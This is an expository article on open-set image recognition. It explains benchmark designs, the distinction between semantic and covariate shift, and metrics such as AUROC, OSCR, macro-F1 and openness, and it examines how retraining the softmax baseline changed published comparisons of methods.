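# How open-set recognition performs when the unknown classes come from another dataset

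## The task, the test designs and the measures

Open-set recognition is an image-classification task in which some test images belong to classes that are not in the training set. Researchers call the training classes known classes and the classes that appear only at test time unknown classes. The classifier has to name the class of an image from a known class and reject an image from an unknown class. In ordinary, closed-set classification, every test image belongs to a training class, so the classifier has no way to reject an image and assigns even an unfamiliar object to one of the training classes. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, credit Walter Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal statement of the problem, in 2013.

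Most experiments simulate the open world with small public image collections. Some researchers split one collection into known and unknown classes. Others train on one collection and take the unknown classes from a second, so the images differ as well as the classes. A high score on the second kind of test could mean that a method detects new classes well, or only that it reacts to a different kind of image. How much each explanation contributes depends on the test design and what the measures count.

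### From one image to a decision

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) define the task formally in *Open-Set Recognition*. The training labels come from a set of classes *C*, and the test labels come from *C* or a separate set *U*. For each test image, the model returns a probability for every class in *C* and a score for whether the image belongs to any class in *C*.

Suppose the known classes are airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the test image shows a porcupine. The last layer of the network outputs one number per known class, the logit; let the four logits be 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

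$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{k \in C} e^{l_k(x)}}$$

where $l_c(x)$ is the logit of class *c* for image *x*. The porcupine gets 0.55 for airplane, 0.20 for automobile and 0.12 each for ship and truck. The usual decision rule, which Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, write out, compares the largest of these probabilities with a threshold. If the probability exceeds the threshold, the classifier outputs that class; otherwise it outputs "unknown". With a threshold of 0.5 the porcupine passes as an airplane. With a threshold of 0.7 the classifier rejects it, correctly, but it now also rejects every real airplane whose top probability falls short of 0.7.

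The largest softmax probability is the standard baseline score for "known", the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Vaze and colleagues propose the maximum logit score (MLS) in its place, which skips the softmax step:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_{c \in C} p_c(x), \qquad \mathrm{MLS}(x) = \max_{c \in C} l_c(x)$$

MSP and MLS can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 7 to each of the porcupine's logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. A photograph of an airplane with logits 9.0, 8.0, 7.5 and 7.5 has the same MSP as the porcupine, 0.55, so no threshold on MSP can separate them, but its MLS is 9.0 and the porcupine's is 2.0. This matters in practice if unknown images tend to produce small logits, and there is some evidence that they do. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a network on handwritten digits, fed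 it characters from another script, and observed that its internal feature vectors were often shorter for the unfamiliar characters, a difference that softmax largely discards.

Out-of-distribution detection is a related task that uses these scores and several of the same test sets. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define it as deciding whether an image comes from the distribution of the training data or from a different one. The original network, not the detector, names the class. The other distribution does not have to contain new classes of object, and two of their test sets are random noise. Vaze and colleagues likewise hold that out-of-distribution detection covers every kind of change in the images, whereas open-set recognition concerns only new classes. They add that the out-of-distribution protocol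 allows extra outlier images during training, which makes scores from the two fields hard to compare.

### Three datasets and four test designs

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. Four of the classes are vehicles and six are animals. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size in 100 narrower classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Its images measure 64×64 pixels, and each class has 500 training and 50 validation images. *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (2024) tests on the validation images because the official test set has no public labels.

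Neal and colleagues introduced most of the designs now in use. In the simplest, they treated six randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown, then averaged the scores over five such draws. Scores vary a good deal with the draw, as their softmax baseline averaged 0.677 with a standard deviation of 0.038 across the five splits.

The CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 tests increase the number of unknown classes. Models train on four CIFAR-10 classes, and the 10 or 50 unknown classes come from CIFAR-100. The known classes are all vehicles and the unknown classes are all animals, so that the two sets don't overlap.

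The last design from Neal and colleagues, the TinyImageNet 20/180 test, has 20 known and 180 unknown classes, all from Tiny ImageNet. They shrank the images to 32×32 pixels, but Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) list the same test at 64×64 in *Class Anchor Clustering*, so two scores for this test may come from images of different sizes.

The remaining design keeps all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and adds a whole other dataset to the test set. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, Shao and colleagues, 2018) brought this design over from out-of-distribution detection and called it "outlier addition". Yoshihashi and colleagues chose it because images from another dataset are more diverse than the classes held out from a single dataset. They used four sets of 10,000 images that Liang and colleagues had made from the test images of Tiny ImageNet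 and of LSUN, a collection of ten kinds of scene, by either cropping the images to 32×32 or shrinking them. They left out the random-noise sets as too easy. Later papers, such as *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (Huang and colleagues, 2022), reuse the same four sets. Others train on CIFAR-10 and use all of CIFAR-100 as the unknowns, or train on CIFAR-100 and use CIFAR-10 as the unknowns.

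The counts of test images below follow from the number of images per class in each dataset.

| Test | Known classes (test images) | Unknown classes (test images) | Type | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six against four | 6 from CIFAR-10 (6,000) | 4 from CIFAR-10 (4,000) | same-dataset | AUROC |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 from CIFAR-10 (4,000) | 10 from CIFAR-100 (1,000) | cross-dataset | AUROC |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 from CIFAR-10 (4,000) | 50 from CIFAR-100 (5,000) | cross-dataset | AUROC |
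| All ten against another dataset | 10 from CIFAR-10 (10,000) | all of Tiny ImageNet, LSUN or similar (10,000) | cross-dataset | macro-F1 or AUROC |
| TinyImageNet 20/180 | 20 from Tiny ImageNet (1,000) | 180 from Tiny ImageNet (9,000) | same-dataset | AUROC |

The TinyImageNet column in results tables reports the 20/180 test, which uses no CIFAR images. Because the column usually appears beside CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, readers can easily mistake it for the score of a CIFAR-10 classifier on Tiny ImageNet images. Scores on the two tests can differ widely. Neal and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.577 for the softmax baseline on the 20/180 test, barely above chance. Liang and colleagues report 0.941 for the same scoring rule with a CIFAR-10 classifier and shrunken Tiny ImageNet images as the unknowns. The networks also differ, but the two scores would measure different things even with the same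 network.

Sun and Dong (2023) also use labels loosely in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*. They place CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 under their "standard-dataset setting", which they define as known and unknown classes from one dataset, although the unknown classes come from CIFAR-100. They also give these tests ten known classes, while the design by Neal and colleagues has four, as does the description in Sun and Dong's earlier paper, *Orthogonal-Coding-Based Feature Generation* (2022).

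### Two kinds of shift

A test set can differ from the training set in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, as when the training set has ships and trucks and the test set has porcupines. Covariate shift is a change in how the images look (their resolution, style or corruption) while the classes stay the same, as when a classifier trained on sharp photographs of ships is given a blurred one. Open-set recognition is about semantic shift, so the correct output for the blurred ship is still "ship".

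In the six-against-four test, all images come from one collection, so there is little or no covariate shift and a detector can use little besides the classes. In a cross-dataset test, the classes and the image source change together, because every unknown image comes from the foreign dataset and every known image from the home one. A detector that measured only the traces that shrinking leaves in the pixels would get a perfect score against shrunken Tiny ImageNet images if those traces were reliable. It would also wrongly reject a shrunken Tiny ImageNet photograph of a truck, but the test can't reveal this error because it contains no such photograph scored as known.

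Vaze and colleagues argue that on CIFAR+10 one cannot tell whether a model responds to the new class or to low-level differences in the images. The four vehicle classes are broad everyday categories, and the CIFAR-100 classes differ from them in no single, well-defined respect. The low-level differences are probably smaller here than with Tiny ImageNet, because the two CIFAR datasets share a format and the images don't need to be cropped or shrunk.

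Liang and colleagues' results show how much image preparation alone can matter. With a DenseNet (a standard type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 0.830 against cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs and 0.704 against shrunken versions of the same photographs. Cropping is not a pure covariate change, since a 32×32 patch of a 64×64 photograph may leave out most of the object, but the unknown classes were equally new to the network in both tests.

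### What the measures count

Closed-set accuracy is the share of known-class test images that the classifier labels correctly when it rejects none. It excludes unknown images, so researchers report it with one of the measures below.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the opposite half of the task. It is the probability that a random known-class image gets a higher "known" score than a random unknown-class image. Take six test images:

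| Image | Score | Top class correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Known A | 0.9 | yes |
| Known B | 0.7 | no |
| Known C | 0.4 | yes |
| Unknown D | 0.8 | – |
| Unknown E | 0.3 | – |
| Unknown F | 0.2 | – |

There are nine pairs of one known and one unknown image. A scores higher than all three unknown images, and B and C each score higher than E and F. The known image therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which lowers the threshold from the top score to the bottom one, plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted, and measures the area under the curve.

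Neal and colleagues chose AUROC because it needs no fixed threshold. Any threshold would be arbitrary, since nobody knows at training time how common unknown images will be. AUROC also does not depend on the ratio of known to unknown images: a second copy of D, E and F would turn seven wins out of nine into fourteen out of eighteen. This makes it easier to compare CIFAR+10, which has 1,000 unknown images, with CIFAR+50, which has 5,000. However, AUROC counts B as a success although the classifier gave it the wrong label, and researchers dispute how well an average over all thresholds describes a system that has to run at one.

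Dhamija and colleagues designed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) to cover both halves of the task. It plots two rates against each other as the threshold θ moves. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) gives the formulas, which in slightly simpler notation are

$$\mathrm{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{|\{\text{known images with the correct top class and } p \ge \theta\}|}{|\{\text{known images}\}|}$$

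$$\mathrm{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{|\{\text{unknown images with } \max_c p_c \ge \theta\}|}{|\{\text{unknown images}\}|}$$

where *p* is the probability of the correct class. CCR stands for correct classification rate and FPR for false positive rate. At θ = 0.5 the classifier accepts A, B and D from the table. Only A is both known and correctly named, so CCR is 1/3; D is the one unknown image that slips through, so FPR is also 1/3. At θ = 0 the classifier accepts everything, and CCR equals the closed-set accuracy, here 2/3.

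Many papers report only the area under this curve and call it OSCR. For the six images it is 5/9, or 0.56, which is the count of pairs from before, minus the two in which B outscored an unknown image, divided by all nine pairs. The area can never exceed either the AUROC or the closed-set accuracy, so a weak classifier gets a low OSCR however well it rejects unknown images. *GHOST* (2025) uses the curve as its main measure but cautions that the area, like AUROC, includes thresholds that no real system would use. Some methods also give so many unknown images a probability of 1, to within numerical precision, that no threshold yields a low false positive rate, and the curve stops before the region that matters for most applications.

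Macro-F1 treats the task as ordinary classification with one extra class, "unknown". For each class, precision (*P*) is the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it, recall (*R*) is the share of the class's images that the classifier assigns to it, and the F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over the known classes and the unknown one, which makes eleven classes when all of CIFAR-10 is known. Sun and Dong's survey averages precision and recall over the classes first and then computes F1 from the averages, which can give a slightly different number.

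Unlike AUROC, macro-F1 needs a fixed threshold, which Yoshihashi and colleagues set at 0.5. A classifier can also get a surprisingly high macro-F1 without rejecting anything. If it names every CIFAR-10 test image correctly and assigns 10,000 unknown images evenly to the ten classes, each known class has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The unknown class has an F1 of 0, so the average over eleven classes is 0.61. With the 93.4% closed-set accuracy of the plain network that Yoshihashi and colleagues trained, the same calculation gives 0.57. Their softmax baseline, which does reject images, scored between 0.64 and 0.65 on the four foreign datasets. A macro-F1 of 0.65 is therefore a poor result, although an AUROC of 0.65 is somewhat above chance, and a score on one measure cannot be converted into a score on the other.

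Macro-F1 also depends on the mix of test images. With 5,000 unknown images instead of 10,000, the score of the perfect classifier that never rejects would rise from 0.61 to 0.73 without any change in its behaviour. Sun and Dong (2022) describe macro-F1 as unaffected by data imbalance, but this is true only in the sense that every class gets equal weight.

### Openness

Openness is meant to express how hard an open-set test is, and its only inputs are numbers of classes. Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, give the formula of Scheirer and colleagues as

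$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

where $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training classes, $N_{\text{target}}$ the number of classes the model has to recognise at test time, and $N_{\text{test}}$ the number of all classes in the test, known and unknown together. Openness is zero when the test has no unknown classes and approaches one as they multiply. CIFAR+10 has four training classes, the same four as targets, and 14 test classes:

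$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4}{14 + 4}} = 1 - 0.667 = 33.3\%$$

CIFAR+50 has 54 test classes:

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4}{54 + 4}} = 1 - 0.371 = 62.9\%$$

The same formula gives an openness of 13.4% for six known and four unknown classes, and 57.4% for the TinyImageNet test with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) calls CIFAR+50 the harder task because it has 50 unknown classes. Miller and colleagues note that visual similarity between known and unknown classes also affects difficulty. Only experiments can show whether scores fall as openness rises.

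Geng and colleagues point out that the openness formula can give negative values, such as about −5% for three target classes, ten training classes and 15 test classes. They replace $N_{\text{target}}$ with $N_{\text{train}}$, which does not change the openness of the tests above because the two are equal there. Neal and colleagues used a different formula, $1 - \sqrt{K/M}$, where *K* is the number of known classes and *M* is the total number of classes. It gives 46.5% for CIFAR+10 and 72.8% for CIFAR+50, so openness values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

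Even when papers use the same formula, a miscount of the classes changes the openness they report. If all ten CIFAR-10 classes are known, openness is 18.4% when the unknowns come from LSUN, which has ten scene classes, and 69.8% when they come from the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021) lists 1,000 classes for the cropped and resized ImageNet sets, but Liang and colleagues made those sets from the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, the formula gives 86.0% for the same images.

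## Published scores and what retraining the baseline did to them

Papers on open-set recognition usually include a table comparing a new method with the softmax baseline and earlier methods. Researchers tend to run only their own method and copy the other scores from earlier papers, so the table compares results that different groups obtained with different networks and training schedules. The baseline score, which was copied most often, turned out to be far too low.

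### The record since 2018

The table gives AUROCs in per cent, from compilations by Vaze and colleagues and Sun and Dong.

| Year | Method | Main idea | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet 20/180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | MSP | plain classifier, softmax score | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| 2018 | OSRCI | trains on generated images as an extra "unknown" class | 83.8 | 82.7 | 58.6 |
| 2019 | C2AE | rejects images that a decoder reconstructs badly | 95.5 | 93.7 | 74.8 |
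| 2020 | OpenHybrid | estimates how typical an image's features are | 96.2 | 95.5 | 79.3 |
| 2021 | PROSER | mixes known-class features to imitate unknown classes | 96.0 | 95.3 | 69.3 |
| 2021 | ARPL+CS | learns, for each class, a point that stands for everything else | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 |
| 2021 | MLS, retrained | plain classifier, longer training, logit score | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| 2022 | CSSR | one small autoencoder per known class | 96.3 | 96.2 | 82.3 |
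| 2022 | PMAL | several typical examples per class | 97.8 | 96.9 | 83.1 |
| 2023 | ConOSR | pulls images of one class together during training | 98.1 | 97.3 | 80.9 |
| 2023 | IT-OSR-TransP | transformer that also trains on unlabelled test images | 99.1 | 99.3 | 94.3 |
| 2023 | HAN-OSFGR | transformer with an added attention network | 99.4 | 99.1 | 94.5 |

Published scores on CIFAR+10 rose from 81.6 to 99.4 in five years. Sun and Dong call recent performance nearly saturated and ask for larger and harder tests.

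The networks changed along with the methods. Reciprocal point learning, the forerunner of ARPL, scored 85.6 on CIFAR+10 with the small convolutional network that Neal and colleagues introduced, and 97.6 with the larger Wide-ResNet. On the TinyImageNet test, the same change raised its score from 70.2 to 80.9. Changing the network can thus raise scores about as much as several years of new methods. The methods in the last two rows of the table use transformers, and IT-OSR-TransP, Sun and Dong's own method, also learns from the unlabelled test images, which almost none of its rivals see in training.

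Copying scores from one paper to another also introduces errors. Vaze and colleagues list PROSER at 85.3 on CIFAR+50, while Huang and colleagues and the survey by Sun and Dong both list it at 95.3, so a digit was probably miscopied. The survey lists the retrained baseline of Vaze and colleagues at 95.4, 93.9 and 82.6, which is close to its softmax version, and leaves out the better logit version. On CIFAR+10, ARPL+CS beats the baseline by 1.7 points in the survey, but the logit baseline beats the published ARPL+CS score by 0.8 points in Vaze and colleagues' table.

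### The macro-F1 record

These macro-F1 scores, also in per cent, come from Huang and colleagues and from Sun and Dong. The tests treated all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known.

| Method | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | Tiny ImageNet, resized | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 63.9 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| C2AE (2019) | 83.7 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| PROSER (2021) | 84.9 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
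| CSSR (2022) | 92.9 | 90.9 | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| RCSSR (2022) | 93.3 | 91.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| ConOSR (2023) | 89.1 | 84.3 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| IT-OSR-TransP (2023) | 97.1 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 97.1 |

Huang and colleagues claim an average gain of 8.3 points for class-specific semantic reconstruction (CSSR). Their method attaches one autoencoder per known class, a small network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, to the end of the classifier. It assigns an image to the class whose autoencoder rebuilds its features best. RCSSR reverses the rule, so that each autoencoder learns what its class is not. The 8.3-point gain is the difference between the averages of RCSSR (93.2) and PROSER (84.9), while CSSR itself gained 7.9. RCSSR's gain shrinks to 7.2 against a 2021 capsule network that averages 86.0 in Sun and Dong's table.

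Huang and colleagues copied the scores for all the rival methods in their comparison, and the thresholds differ. They set their own threshold so that 95% of known images are accepted. The softmax scores match those that Yoshihashi and colleagues obtained with a threshold of 0.5, which are only slightly higher than those of a classifier that never rejects an image. Much of the gap between 65 and 93 may therefore reflect the choice of threshold.

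Huang and colleagues make a fairer comparison elsewhere in the same paper. They trained the same network with an ordinary linear last layer, kept the training settings fixed, and measured AUROC against five test sets from other datasets. The plain network averaged 94.4 and CSSR 97.4, with closed-set accuracies of 96.8% and 96.9%. The three-point gain is substantial because it removes more than half of the plain network's shortfall from 100, but the plain network was already strong. Separately, resizing left flaws in some of these images. The paper's macro-F1 table leaves out the retrained network.

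### Retraining the baseline

Vaze and colleagues traced the figure of 57.7 on the TinyImageNet test, which almost every later comparison reprints, to the original code of Neal and colleagues. That code trained every model for only 30 epochs, an epoch being one pass over the training images. They then trained the same small network themselves and changed the recipe step by step:

| Recipe | Closed-set accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
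|---|---|---|
| Copied baseline, 30 epochs | – | 57.7 |
| 100 epochs | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| + MLS in place of MSP | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| + 200 epochs and a smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| + stronger augmentation | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| + 600 epochs | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| + gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| + label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| + an ensemble of five networks | 85.3 | 84.0 |

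Augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a little less than full probability and to spread the rest over the other classes.

The single-network result of 83.0 is 25.3 points above the copied baseline. The first step alone accounted for 11.2 of those points, so nearly half of the baseline's apparent weakness came from undertraining. The new scoring rule added 0.7 points at the step where Vaze and colleagues introduced it. They chose the augmentation and smoothing settings by closed-set accuracy on held-out images of the known classes, so no unknown class influenced the recipe.

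Across six standard tests (the three in the first table, the six-against-four split of CIFAR-10 and two tests with images of digits), the retrained MLS baseline beat the copied baseline by 15.6 points on average. It averaged 0.7 points above the best earlier scores and set new records on four of the six tests. Most of the improvement came from training. On CIFAR+10, for example, the retrained network reached 95.6 with the old softmax score, 14.0 points above the copied figure, and switching to MLS added another 2.3 points.

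Vaze and colleagues also trained rival methods with the improved recipe, which can isolate what a method contributes in a way that a table of copied scores cannot. ARPL+CS rose to 98.1 on CIFAR+10, 96.7 on CIFAR+50 and 82.5 on the TinyImageNet test, against 97.9, 96.5 and 83.0 for the plain classifier. Over all six tests the two differed by 0.03 points on average, so ARPL+CS added close to nothing. OSRCI improved too, but reached only 91.1 on CIFAR+10 and 62.6 on the TinyImageNet test, well below the plain classifier. They also trained OpenHybrid under their conditions, but it fell far short of its published scores, probably because the original used about ten times as many epochs and a batch size ten times as large. It is therefore still unknown whether OpenHybrid adds anything to a plain classifier trained for as many epochs.

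Retraining also raised the baseline's scores on same-dataset tests, by 25.9 points on the six-against-four test and 25.3 on the TinyImageNet test, so longer training did improve the detection of new classes. The gains on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 were smaller, about 16 points each, but these tests had less room for improvement. Retraining removed 89% of the remaining error on CIFAR+10 and 60% on the TinyImageNet test. This design cannot show whether the larger proportional gain on CIFAR+10 came from learning the four vehicle classes better or from greater sensitivity to the different source of the unknown images.

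Vaze and colleagues also tested MLS with other whole datasets as the unknowns, but copied the competing methods' published scores. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, their well-trained network averaged 95.1 over six such datasets, against 90.9 for the copied softmax baseline and 94.1 for the best copied competitor. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it averaged 80.8, below an older method's 84.1. Their network had a stronger training recipe than the softmax baseline, so the comparison mixes the effects of the recipe and the scoring rule, as the older tables do.

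### Scores from 2026

Recent work confirms that the copied baseline was too low. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) trained the small network of Neal and colleagues for 100 epochs and averaged five trials. The plain classifier reached 93.7 with MSP and 96.6 with MLS on CIFAR+10, and 91.6 with MSP on CIFAR+50. This moderate schedule put the CIFAR+10 softmax score 12 points above the copied 81.6. ARPL, without its generated "confusing samples", gained only 0.2 on CIFAR+10 with either scoring rule (93.9 and 96.8). Van den Bergh and colleagues call its advantage consistent but negligible, although they still regard it as the state of the art among methods that train on known classes only.

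The two groups use the same network and class splits, so their agreement is good evidence about this setup but weaker evidence about larger networks.

Baselines still vary widely from paper to paper. *TriScore* (2026) proposes a new way to score images with an existing classifier. On a test with 20 known Tiny ImageNet classes, it reports AUROCs of 71.7 for MSP and 73.6 for MLS. Together with the results above, this gives MSP scores of 57.7, 68.9, 71.7 and 82.7 on tests of this kind. That 25-point range is larger than the gap between most pairs of rival methods. MLS does not always beat MSP. With six known CIFAR-10 classes, *TriScore* reports 85.5 for MSP and 84.7 for MLS. Its "CIFAR-50" column appears to be a different test from CIFAR+50.

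### Why a more accurate classifier might reject better

Vaze and colleagues noticed that the recipes that raised AUROC also raised closed-set accuracy. They trained a plain classifier, ARPL and ARPL+CS on the standard tests and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. On ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes and many types of network, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports the same tendency for recognizing actions from a handful of examples, with two networks and five datasets.

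The 0.95 correlation pools tests of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to separate from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard on both counts, so the correlation would be high even if no change to a classifier ever helped it reject unknown classes. The steps in the TinyImageNet table above, where the correlation was 0.93, are better evidence because the dataset and the network stay the same. Even so, each step changed more than accuracy. Label smoothing raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6, whereas the move to 200 epochs raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2.

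Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations. One is calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right:

$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A perfectly calibrated classifier correctly labels 70% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.7. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss would lead to perfect calibration if the training data were infinite. A classifier with a lower test error is presumably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence is a more reliable sign that something is wrong with an image, perhaps that it belongs to no known class. The inference to unknown classes is weak because calibration concerns images of known classes. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on ships and trucks may still give a porcupine a confidence of 0.99.

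The other explanation concerns the size of the feature vector, the list of numbers φ that the network computes for an image just before the logits. The logit of class *j* is the product of φ with a weight vector $w_j$, and the loss for an image of class *c* is

$$L = -w_c \cdot \phi + \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot \phi}$$

Suppose there are two classes and the logits are 2 for the correct class and 0 for the wrong one. The loss is 0.13. Doubling the length of φ doubles the logits and cuts the loss to 0.02, so training favours long vectors for images that the network gets right. If the logits are swapped, the loss is 2.13. Doubling φ then raises the loss to 4.02 and halving φ lowers it to 1.31, so training shortens the vectors of images that confuse the network.

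An unknown image that resembles a confusing one should also get a short vector and small logits, so MLS should reject it. Vaze and colleagues checked this on the six-against-four test. At the start of training, the average vector was about equally long for known and unknown images, but the vectors of the known images grew much more as training went on. Vector length alone separated known from unknown images very well. This pattern may not hold at every scale, since Van den Bergh and colleagues cite a finding that unknown images had the longer vectors on large-scale data.

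### Where accuracy and rejection part ways

Sun and Dong find that methods with higher accuracy usually have higher AUROC, but with many counterexamples. On the TinyImageNet test, ConOSR has an accuracy of 66.1% and an AUROC of 80.9, while the capsule network has a higher accuracy (77.4%) but a lower AUROC (71.5). These results come from different papers with different training recipes, so they show only that accuracy does not determine a method's AUROC, and controlled experiments are more informative.

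In *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation*, Jia, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained seven networks on Tiny ImageNet with and without augmentations that combine two images. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Both raised accuracy and lowered AUROC in all seven networks. With VGG-16, CutMix took accuracy from 80.9% to 84.3% and AUROC from 80.8 to 75.0. With ResNet-101, it took accuracy from 86.7% to 87.1% and AUROC from 84.0 to 82.6. Augmentations that alter one image at a time raised both measures.

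Their explanation fits the account of feature size. A mixed image has two partly correct classes, so the network learns to produce smaller features and logits for it, and the gap in size between known and unknown images narrows. Training the network to imitate a second one that had never trained on mixed images recovered part of the drop, raising VGG-16's score from 75.0 to 78.2.

Another controlled study reached the opposite result for the same two augmentations. In *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition*, Rabin, Davis and colleagues used a different "known" score. They averaged the feature vectors of the training images in each class and scored each test image by its distance to the nearest class average. All ten CIFAR-10 classes were known and all of CIFAR-100 was unknown. The network, a ResNet-18, and the 500-epoch schedule stayed fixed while they added one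 technique at a time, with three runs each:

| Technique | Closed-set accuracy (%) | AUROC of the distance score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.97 | 0.65 |
| Weight decay | 94.76 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 93.16 | 0.80 |
| MixUp | 95.30 | 0.83 |
| CutMix | 95.27 | 0.89 |

Weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small during training, raised AUROC by 0.23 and accuracy by less than two points, though that accuracy gain removed a quarter of the classification errors. Label smoothing is stronger evidence that AUROC can improve without accuracy, because it raised AUROC by 0.15 and left accuracy almost unchanged. In a single run, ResNet-101, a much deeper network than ResNet-18, had lower accuracy but a higher AUROC, 0.70. Rabin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models generally reject unknown images better, but not always. They also measured why weight decay improved the distance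 score. Images of each known class lay closer to their class average, and the averages of different classes lay further apart, which left more empty space for unknown images.

The result does not overturn that of Vaze and colleagues, for two reasons. First, Rabin and colleagues write that the earlier work raised accuracy by using larger models, but on the small tests Vaze and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the training, much as Rabin and colleagues did. Second, the scores differ, because Rabin and colleagues report only measures of distance between features. Their starting point of 0.65 is also weak compared with the 86.3 per cent that Huang and colleagues list for a plain softmax classifier on the same pair of datasets. Without weight decay the distance score works badly, and adding it may mainly have raised that score to the level the ordinary baseline already reaches.

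CutMix raised AUROC under a distance score but lowered it in the tests by Jia and colleagues, who attribute the drop to smaller logits. Smaller logits hurt a score that depends on their size, but they need not hurt one that measures where a feature vector lies relative to the class averages. The two sets of tests also used different datasets and networks, so this explanation remains a conjecture until someone computes both scores for the same trained networks. If it is right, a training technique's effect on rejection depends on the score used with it.

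### Gains and the spread across class splits

Vaze and colleagues give the standard deviation of AUROC across the five class splits for their first round of training, before the improved recipe:

| Method | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet 20/180 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1.23 | 1.36 |
| OSRCI | 1.47 | 3.02 |
| ARPL | 0.44 | 1.63 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.23 | 1.55 |

The gains from retraining the baseline are far outside this range. On CIFAR+50 the gain is 16.0 points, about thirteen times the standard deviation of the softmax baseline, and on the TinyImageNet test it is almost nineteen times the standard deviation. The strongest convolutional methods differ by much less. On the TinyImageNet test, PMAL scored 83.1, the retrained MLS baseline 83.0, ARPL+CS with the same recipe 82.5 and CSSR 82.3. These four scores span 0.8 points, about half a standard deviation. The average of five splits varies less than a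 single split, with a standard error of roughly 0.6 or 0.7 points here, but that is still too large to rank the four methods.

Two methods can be compared more precisely when they run on the same five splits, because a hard split lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score. Published tables rarely allow this comparison because they give only the averages. Van den Bergh and colleagues ran ARPL and the plain classifier on the same splits, and ARPL scored higher with each scoring rule, by 0.2 points on CIFAR+10. The standard deviations of the scores were between 0.4 and 0.8. A gap that small can be consistent and still matter little next to the 2.9 points that the plain classifier gained in the same experiment from replacing MSP with MLS.

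## Experiments that change the number of unknown classes

In published tables, nearly every method scores lower on CIFAR+50 than on CIFAR+10. AUROC is an average over unknown images, so adding unknown classes changes it only if they are easier or harder than the classes already in the test. The common explanation that more unknown classes make a task harder, which *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* states as a general rule, is therefore wrong for AUROC.

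### AUROC as an average over unknown classes

Fix a trained network and a set of known test images. Each unknown class *u* then has its own AUROC, $A_u$, which is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random image of class *u*. Let $\pi_u$ be the share of unknown test images that belong to class *u*. Picking a random unknown image is the same as picking a class with probability $\pi_u$ and then a random image from that class, so

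$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{known}} > s_{\text{unknown}}) = \sum_u \pi_u \, P(s_{\text{known}} > s_u) = \sum_u \pi_u A_u$$

where *s* is the "known" score. Ties count as half a win on both sides of the equation and change nothing. Every CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so in CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 the weights are equal and the AUROC is the plain average of the per-class AUROCs.

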